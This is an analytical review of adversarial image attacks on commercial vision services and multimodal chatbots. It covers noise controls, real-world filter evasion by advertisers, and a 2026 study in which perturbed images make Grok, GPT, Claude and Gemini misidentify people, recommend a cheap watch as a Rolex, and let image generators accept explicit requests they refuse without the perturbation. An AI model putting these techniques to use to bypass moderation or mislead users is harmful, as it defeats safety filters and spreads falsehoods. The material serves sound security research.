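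Amazon is the exception. No ordinary edit had a success rate above 54% there, even though the densest impulse noise altered images at least as much as the feature attack, whose RMSD stayed below 25.5. The feature attack's success rate of about 90% on Amazon is therefore hard to explain by degraded image quality. Goodman and Wei suspect that Amazon preprocesses images thoroughly. Such preprocessing might remove random dots but leave a smoother, computed pattern intact.

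### Ordinary edits on content detectors

Li and colleagues studied eleven detectors for pornography, violence and politicians on Amazon, Google, Microsoft Azure, Baidu and Alibaba. Before the test, they discarded every picture the detector had not flagged, so errors on unaltered images couldn't inflate the results. This sometimes left few images, such as 30 of 100 violent pictures on Google. They also required a complete change of verdict, so a drop from "VERY_LIKELY" to "LIKELY" did not count.

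At least one common edit reached 100% or close to it on every detector. But for impulse noise and brightness, Li and colleagues raised the strength until the verdict changed, which makes a rate near 100% almost inevitable. Edits that they applied once give a better idea of ordinary sensitivity:

| Edit | Lowest rate among the eleven detectors | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2% | 76% |
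| Conversion to grey | 0% | 84% |
| Conversion to pure black and white | 88% | 100% |

Gaussian noise and conversion to greyscale left the content clear. Conversion to pure black and white removed a lot of detail from most pictures, although politicians remained easy to recognise. Strong brightness changes also damaged the images badly. The high rates come mostly from edits that any viewer would notice.

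The same Gaussian noise misled one of Baidu's detectors on 2% of images and another on 76%, so a noise control run on one of a company's detectors would be weak evidence about the others.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues altered only the background of 100 animal photographs. Painting the background white misled VGG-16 on 80% of them, ResNet-50 on 58%, Inception v3 on 38% and Baidu's animal classifier on 40%. Doubling the background's pixel values misled the public networks on 25% to 53% but never misled Baidu's classifier. A public network can therefore be a rough guide to a service's sensitivity to one edit but a misleading guide for another.

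Commercial face detectors also vary in which distortions they tolerate. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on photographs altered with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. Google's detector handled noise best, possibly because it filters images first, while Microsoft's handled zoom blur much better on two of the datasets. A follow-up, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), added three academic detectors and found that leading models generally handled natural noise poorly.

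A noise filter can also remove sensitivity to random noise without changing the model. When Hosseini and colleagues filtered their noisy images before uploading them, Google returned mostly the same labels as for the originals. For a gazelle image with 10% noise, Google's labels were "Ecosystem", "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower". After filtering, Google returned all eight original labels, with scores within a point of the original ones. If a provider adds such a filter, the results of noise controls run before the change no longer apply.

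### Noise rarely produces a chosen label

Random changes are far less effective when the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. In the laboratory noise test of Liu and colleagues, the strongest noise had an RMSD of 36.5 and misled the five public networks on 33% to 64% of images. The matching rate, the share of images given the attacker's chosen label, was 0% on every network. Noise can move an image out of the region for its correct label, but nothing directs it towards one particular label out of 1,000.

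Better attacks also seem to affect the misclassification rate and the target rate differently. Zhao, Liu and Larson compared two losses on Google. The two removed the correct labels equally often, but one produced the target more than twice as often as the other. We would expect this if much of the misclassification came from the size of the change to the image and the target rate came from its direction.

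Noise is therefore an implausible explanation for the stronger targeted results on Google, such as the 68% in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* and the 50% in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, where Google returned only labels with a confidence above 50%. One image in *Everywhere Attack* received its target label, "American lobster", with a score of 0.89. The examples in that paper are hand-picked, but random changes would hardly ever produce such a result.

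The laboratory result does not fully carry over to commercial services, because the laboratory networks had to return one exact label, while judges of commercial services accept synonyms and broader terms anywhere in a list. Google tended to give the noisy pictures of Hosseini and colleagues nature labels, such as "Ecosystem", "Forest", "Flower" and "Bird". If the airplane's target had been a jacamar and the judges accepted "bird", plain noise would have counted as a success. Even a targeted test therefore needs a noise control when the target is something like a bird or a plant, or when the judges accept many synonyms for it. Noise is unlikely to produce labels such as "lobster" or "parachute", so a control adds little for those targets.

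### Which results need a control

Non-targeted rates most need a comparison with noise, especially when any change of the top label counts. For example, noise probably accounts for only part of the 85.2% rate of *StyLess* on Google, because in the laboratory noise with an RMSD of 14.4, close to the maximum under a budget of 16, misled the public networks on only 6% to 12% of images. But the cat photographs show that a commercial service can be far more sensitive than this under a loose scoring rule. If the two sets of images have a similar RMSD, the lead of *StyLess* over an older attack is evidence that the choice of pattern matters, but it doesn't show how much of either rate noise alone would have produced.

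The average rates reported by Mao and colleagues are weaker evidence of transfer, because their own random images did better. Clarifai's misclassification rates are evidence of intermediate strength, since noise alone probably doesn't explain them.

### The missing experiment

A proper control would use the same photographs, the same service and the same day. The date matters because, as *Requirements of API Documentation* notes, these services change without adequate notice to developers. The researcher would upload four versions of each photograph in random order and in the same file format:

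- the unaltered photograph
- the adversarial image
- the photograph with the adversarial changes shuffled to random positions
- the photograph with the changes computed for a different photograph

Shuffling the changes among pixels preserves the RMSD and the largest change exactly, except where a pixel value would fall below 0 or above 255. It is too weak a control by itself because it destroys any smoothness in the pattern. If a service shrinks an image by averaging blocks of two by two pixels, it halves the RMSD of independent noise but barely weakens a smooth alteration. Adversarial changes made for another photograph keep their smoothness and lose only their fit to the picture. But some patterns work on many photographs, so if the service mislabels an image with these borrowed changes, the cause could still be transfer. In a targeted test, the borrowed changes should come from an image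 with a different target, which would also measure accidental matches.

One person should then score all the answers by the same rule, without knowing which version produced each one. Only the photographs where the results differ would count, as with the two attacks on Clarifai. Suppose 100 photographs are tested, and the adversarial image alone misleads the service on 25 and the shuffled version alone on 10. If the computed pattern made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The experiment would take 400 uploads and cost 60 cents at Google's 2019 price.

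## What an attacker could gain in practice

The researchers counted it as a success when Google's service returned "Vertebrate" for an altered barn owl, but nobody could have gained anything from that error. A wrong label does harm only if it serves the attacker's goal and the picture still serves its purpose for the people meant to see it. The alteration must also survive the platform's resizing and compression, and there must be no easier way to get the same result.

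In many uses of a labelling service, the person who uploads a picture wants correct labels and has no reason to attack, as when a customer indexes a photo collection. People may have a motive to fool the service when they supply the picture and someone else relies on the labels. Content screening is the obvious case, because the platform pays for the service while its users supply the pictures, some of which are forbidden.

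### The case for concern

A query-based attack sends a service thousands of similar images, but an adversarial image prepared in advance needs only one upload. This difference matters most when failed attempts are punished severely. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a social media site might ban a user the first time they try to post a pornographic picture. Such a rule would stop a query-based attack almost at once, while an attacker with a prepared image would risk a ban on only one upload.

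Preparation is also cheap because surrogate models are free, and the service's operator can't observe the work done on them. The same attack can also succeed on several services, as the targeted attack S4ST did on Google, Azure and Baidu. In a separate passage of the 2018 paper he co-wrote with Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow argues that the number of errors a model makes is a poor measure of its security. It matters more whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them, and use them against many models. Transferable images suit attackers on all three counts.

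Even a low success rate can be enough for someone who needs only one success. Suppose each image has an 18% chance, which was the matching rate on Clarifai. If the attempts were independent, ten different images would give the attacker a chance of

1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 86%

Real attempts are not independent, because if one image fails to fool a service, similar images will probably fail too. The attacker may also lose an account with each failure. But anyone can buy access to a commercial service and test images on it privately before using them on a platform that relies on the same service.

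### Why attackers rarely need an invisible change

Gilmer and colleagues looked for an attack that someone would want to carry out on a real product or service and that required the altered picture to be indistinguishable from the original, but they found no convincing example. Some of the attacks they considered realistic required the picture to keep its content, look like a genuine input, or deliver a message such as an advertisement, while others placed no constraint on the attacker. The table lists several of their scenarios.

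| Attacker's goal | What the input must still do for people | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|
| Stream a boxing match without permission | Entertain viewers, who know about the piracy | Crop the video or film a television screen |
| Make self-driving cars miss a stop sign | Nothing | Cover the sign or knock it over |
| Avoid fines from traffic cameras | Look like an ordinary number plate if the police stop the car | Clear spray or fake mud |
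| Enter a building as someone else | Convince the guards at the door | A good disguise, which fools the guards as well |
| Cash a cheque for too much money | Convince a bank teller who checks it later | Ordinary forgery |

A subtle change can still help an attacker, because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But if it fails, the attacker can try a visible change or a different image.

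The simplest attack is to submit unaltered pictures and hope that the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It has a good chance of working on some commercial services: Google's detector, for example, missed most of the unaltered violent pictures that Li and colleagues had collected. Someone who wants to post a violent picture, and doesn't mind which one, therefore has little reason to make an adversarial image.

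### What people who evade filters do

The best evidence on images in real use comes from advertisers of illegal products in China. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, collected about four million images from the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo between March and August 2018, and built a tool to find pornographic advertisements that evade filters. The tool first looked for text or QR codes, since an advertisement needs a contact address. It then located the people in each image and checked each person's region separately for explicit content. Finally, it kept only images that at least one of four detectors had missed. The detectors were the commercial services of Google, Baidu and Clarifai, and a public model from Yahoo.

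The tool found 4,353 such images. The advertisers had used crude and visible edits, often several at once:

| Edit | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Colour changes | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlay | 1.0% |

All four detectors missed 35.6% of these images. The collection excluded every image that all four had caught, so this is not a general failure rate. The tool was also wrong on about 9% of the images in a 500-image trial, so some of the images counted as missed may have been harmless.

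Yuan and colleagues also searched the collection for images with almost invisible changes that had evaded every detector, but found none. To test whether their tool could detect such images, they made 200 of them against Yahoo's model with a standard gradient method. Yahoo's model classified all 200 as harmless, while the tool detected 196. If such images had been common on the two sites, the tool would probably have found some. The result covers only two Chinese platforms in 2018, and attackers may have changed their methods since.

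The advertisers seem to have cared more about volume than subtlety. In one campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of a single picture. Evading the detectors did not protect most of the accounts for long. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted these images.

#### Phishing pages and incident reports

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) later reached a similar conclusion about phishing, where criminals imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they examined the records of a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 screenshots that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers went through about half of these before they had 100 that might be adversarial images. The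 most common tricks, none of which requires a surrogate, were changing the style of the company name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20).

However, the sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure, so it would have missed any page with a computed alteration that worked well enough for the detector to pass it confidently. Apruzzese and colleagues also say that they cannot be certain how anyone made a given image without asking the attacker.

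Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a 2023 talk on the paper, they said that they had found no real incident caused by adversarial examples, and their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work for the lack of evidence in its own field, network intrusion detection.

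None of these studies documents an incident in which someone used adversarial images transferred from a surrogate model against a commercial vision service. This is only moderate evidence that it hasn't happened, because a keyword search finds an incident only if somebody noticed it and described it in the terms researchers use. Attacks that depend on going unnoticed are the most likely to be missing.

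#### The rest of the system

A platform also has defences that don't involve images. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The first checks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for accounts that behave like a spammer's. Only the fourth examines the content, so a perfect adversarial image defeats just one layer. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible and may get different responses to the same post, which makes it hard to learn from failures.

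The effort an attack takes also matters. The head of AI at the security company Sophos, whom the paper quotes, argued that most of it goes into building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common signature, not into computing an adversarial example. Query counts don't measure this work. In a 2021 contest to disguise phishing pages, the winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on day 42, partly because they had waited to see what their rivals did. The third-placed contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. A transfer attack needs very few queries, but someone still has to choose the pictures, run the surrogates and handle the failures.

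### When people trust the model's answer

The argument against invisible changes assumes that the attacker only wants to get a picture past a machine. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) accept that simpler methods often worked in earlier scenarios, but argue that chatbots have created new scenarios. People on the social network X ask the chatbot Grok whether a picture is real, and shoppers ask ChatGPT which of two products to buy. These users assume that the model interprets the picture as they do. If an invisible change makes the model misinterpret it, the model's answer can spread the attacker's falsehood to people who would not have believed the attacker.

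Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's response serves the attacker's goal and people who see the exchange cannot distinguish it from a reference exchange the attacker has chosen, usually an innocent one. An attack therefore fails if the picture is visibly doctored, which warns the user, or if it looks innocent but leaves the model's answer unchanged. In attacks on content moderation, the human audience must still recognise the forbidden content while the model does not.

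Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent these attacks, because the model breaks no rule by answering honestly about what it perceives. That honesty also limits the attacker, since a chatbot with access to the news will not say that a living celebrity has died, whatever image it receives. An attacker who also writes the question can do more. In one example, users see a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, while the model perceives a portrait of Elon Musk. When asked who this is, the model correctly identifies the portrait, but beside the headline its answer falsely implies that Musk has died.

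This only partly supplies the example that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. Someone scrolling through posts doesn't have the original picture for comparison, so the altered one has to avoid suspicion, which is a weaker requirement than being indistinguishable. Some of these goals can also be achieved more easily by forging a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, which anyone can do in a few minutes. The two most convincing cases are a chatbot that replies publicly from its own account, where forgery is less useful because readers can check that the answer is genuine, and a shopping assistant that makes the choice itself, where forgery is no use at all.

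#### The results

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used an old method to find out how much an attacker could do without a new one. They matched embeddings on several public CLIP models with projected gradient descent, using 15,000 steps and usually a perturbation budget of 8.

| Test | Altered images | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls a real historical event fake | 8 | 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |
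| Model names the person the attacker chose | 90 | 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 54.4% (Grok 4.2) |
| Model fails to name the real person | 90 | 84.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 95.6% (Grok 4.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Image generator accepts a request it should refuse because of explicit content | 100 | 70% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) | 100% (Grok Imagine) |
| Image generator accepts a request that breaks a narrower rule, such as one protecting public figures | 100 per rule | 81% (Grok Imagine) | 86% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |

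The paper's headline range of 22% to 100% covers the identity and moderation tests. As on the labelling services, removing the right answer was much easier than producing a chosen wrong one. The tests were smaller than the number of images suggests, because 90 images came from photographs of only ten people and the 100 explicit images came from ten originals. The identity tests exclude GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refused to name people in photographs.

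In the moderation tests, the generators refused every request with the unaltered forbidden pictures, so errors on ordinary inputs can't explain the results. Zhang and colleagues also checked by hand that the generated images kept the original content. They suspect that the part of the system that screens requests relies on the embedding, while the part that draws the new picture follows the visible content. The attack also worked on two commercial detectors of explicit images, which classified the originals as pornographic with an average confidence above 98% but the altered versions as neutral with a confidence of about 91%.

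The historical photographs are weaker evidence because the published rates cover only the altered versions, not the originals or copies with random noise. The altered photographs really are doctored, so a noise control is especially important here. In a printed example, ChatGPT calls a picture of a real event fake because it "appears altered / synthetic", which is true of the file. Noise alone might have provoked some of these answers. As with target labels, noise is a much less plausible explanation when a model names the celebrity the attacker chose.

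Shopping offers the clearest financial motive. All the models that Zhang and colleagues tested preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one, but they all recommended the cheaper watch after an alteration to its image made it resemble a Rolex to them. Buyers, and anyone who later audited the listing, would notice if a dishonest seller posted a photograph of a real Rolex instead, whereas an almost invisible change gives the seller an excuse. The test used only a handful of products, and the version with ChatGPT's browser agent used a doctored screenshot of Amazon's search results, so it doesn't show how often the trick would work in a live shop.

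#### Screenshots

An altered picture is of little use to an attacker on social media if copying it removes the alteration. Zhang and colleagues report that a screenshot of any altered image in their paper can mislead reverse image search, which finds web pages that contain a similar picture. A screenshot records the picture as it appears on the screen, often at a different size, so the alteration must have survived some loss of detail. For an altered photograph of Donald Trump, Google's search returned results about Elon Musk. A user who distrusts a chatbot's answer and checks it with the search engine could therefore get the same wrong answer. The paper gives no success rates for screenshots, so it is unclear how much taking a screenshot weakens the attack.

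### Where the attack fails

Text in the image is the main obstacle for an attacker. Zhang and colleagues took a screenshot of a news article about a man arrested for drug dealing and tried to make models identify him as Musk. The attack failed on every model when they altered only the photograph, but when they altered the whole screenshot, including the text, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk in all five attempts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused to name anyone, and the other two models named neither man.

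Refusing to identify people is only a partial defence. When shown an altered article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 named Musk every time, even though the headline contained Ahn's name. The attack can fail if the question directs the model to the text, such as by asking what the article says about the person, because the model then reads the headline and finds the right name.

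Medicine packages also carry a lot of text, and the attack needed a perturbation budget of 32, four times the usual, to work on them. At that budget, five of the six models described an acne drug that causes birth defects as safe to take in pregnancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and warned against it.

Long answers can expose the deception. When Grok mistook a common painkiller for the acne drug, it named the acne drug in its explanation, which an attentive user might notice. Grok left out the explanation when asked to answer in a single sentence. An attacker can therefore hide the mistake this way only if they control the question.

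Faint features of the target can also be visible in high-resolution pictures, even at a budget of 4 or 8. An attacker can't simply lower the budget to hide them, because almost none of the identity attacks produced the chosen name at a budget of 4. Zhang and colleagues reply that an attack can succeed even if it fools only some of the people who see it.

They observed that Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all mistook a portrait and its altered copy for two different people, but correctly picked out the altered one by its visible noise when asked which image had been manipulated. A platform could ask the model that question before using its answer. Nobody has measured how often this check would wrongly flag ordinary grainy photographs, and attackers would adapt to it.

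### How providers have responded

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. They received no reply. In their account of the disclosure, they mention no other provider, although the attacks also worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Google's 2023 criteria for rewarding reports of AI vulnerabilities included adversarial perturbations only if an attacker could reliably cause a misclassification in a security control and exploit it. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separately list wrong outputs that pose no such threat. Most of the published tests on labelling services would probably not meet the condition, because failing to label a cat in a picture puts nobody at risk. The explicit-content test by Jia and colleagues comes closer, since platforms use such ratings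 to block pictures.

About two years later, Google set up a separate reward programme for AI, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products, and two of its security managers admitted that the scope of the rewards had not always been clear. It isn't possible to tell from the total whether any of the money was for reports of adversarial images.

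Providers are unlikely to fix the underlying weakness soon. Zhang and colleagues cite an evaluation that broke all thirteen published defences it tested. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial images, holds up better but lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Gilmer and colleagues had already objected to that trade-off, because a model that makes more ordinary errors is easier to fool with unaltered images. Even if a defence stopped 95% of attempts, an attacker who tried 45 variants would have a 90% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent. A platform that counts failed uploads could intervene well before the 45th, but it would not see variants tested elsewhere.

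Zhang and colleagues have more hope for changes to the systems around the model. Chatbots could describe an image before judging it, which would expose many of the mistakes. Platforms could limit how far a chatbot's answers spread, or send corrections to people who saw a false one. Cameras could attach a cryptographic signature that ties a picture to the device that took it. Signatures would work better for news photographs, where a missing one is a reason for doubt, than for product pictures, which honest sellers routinely edit.
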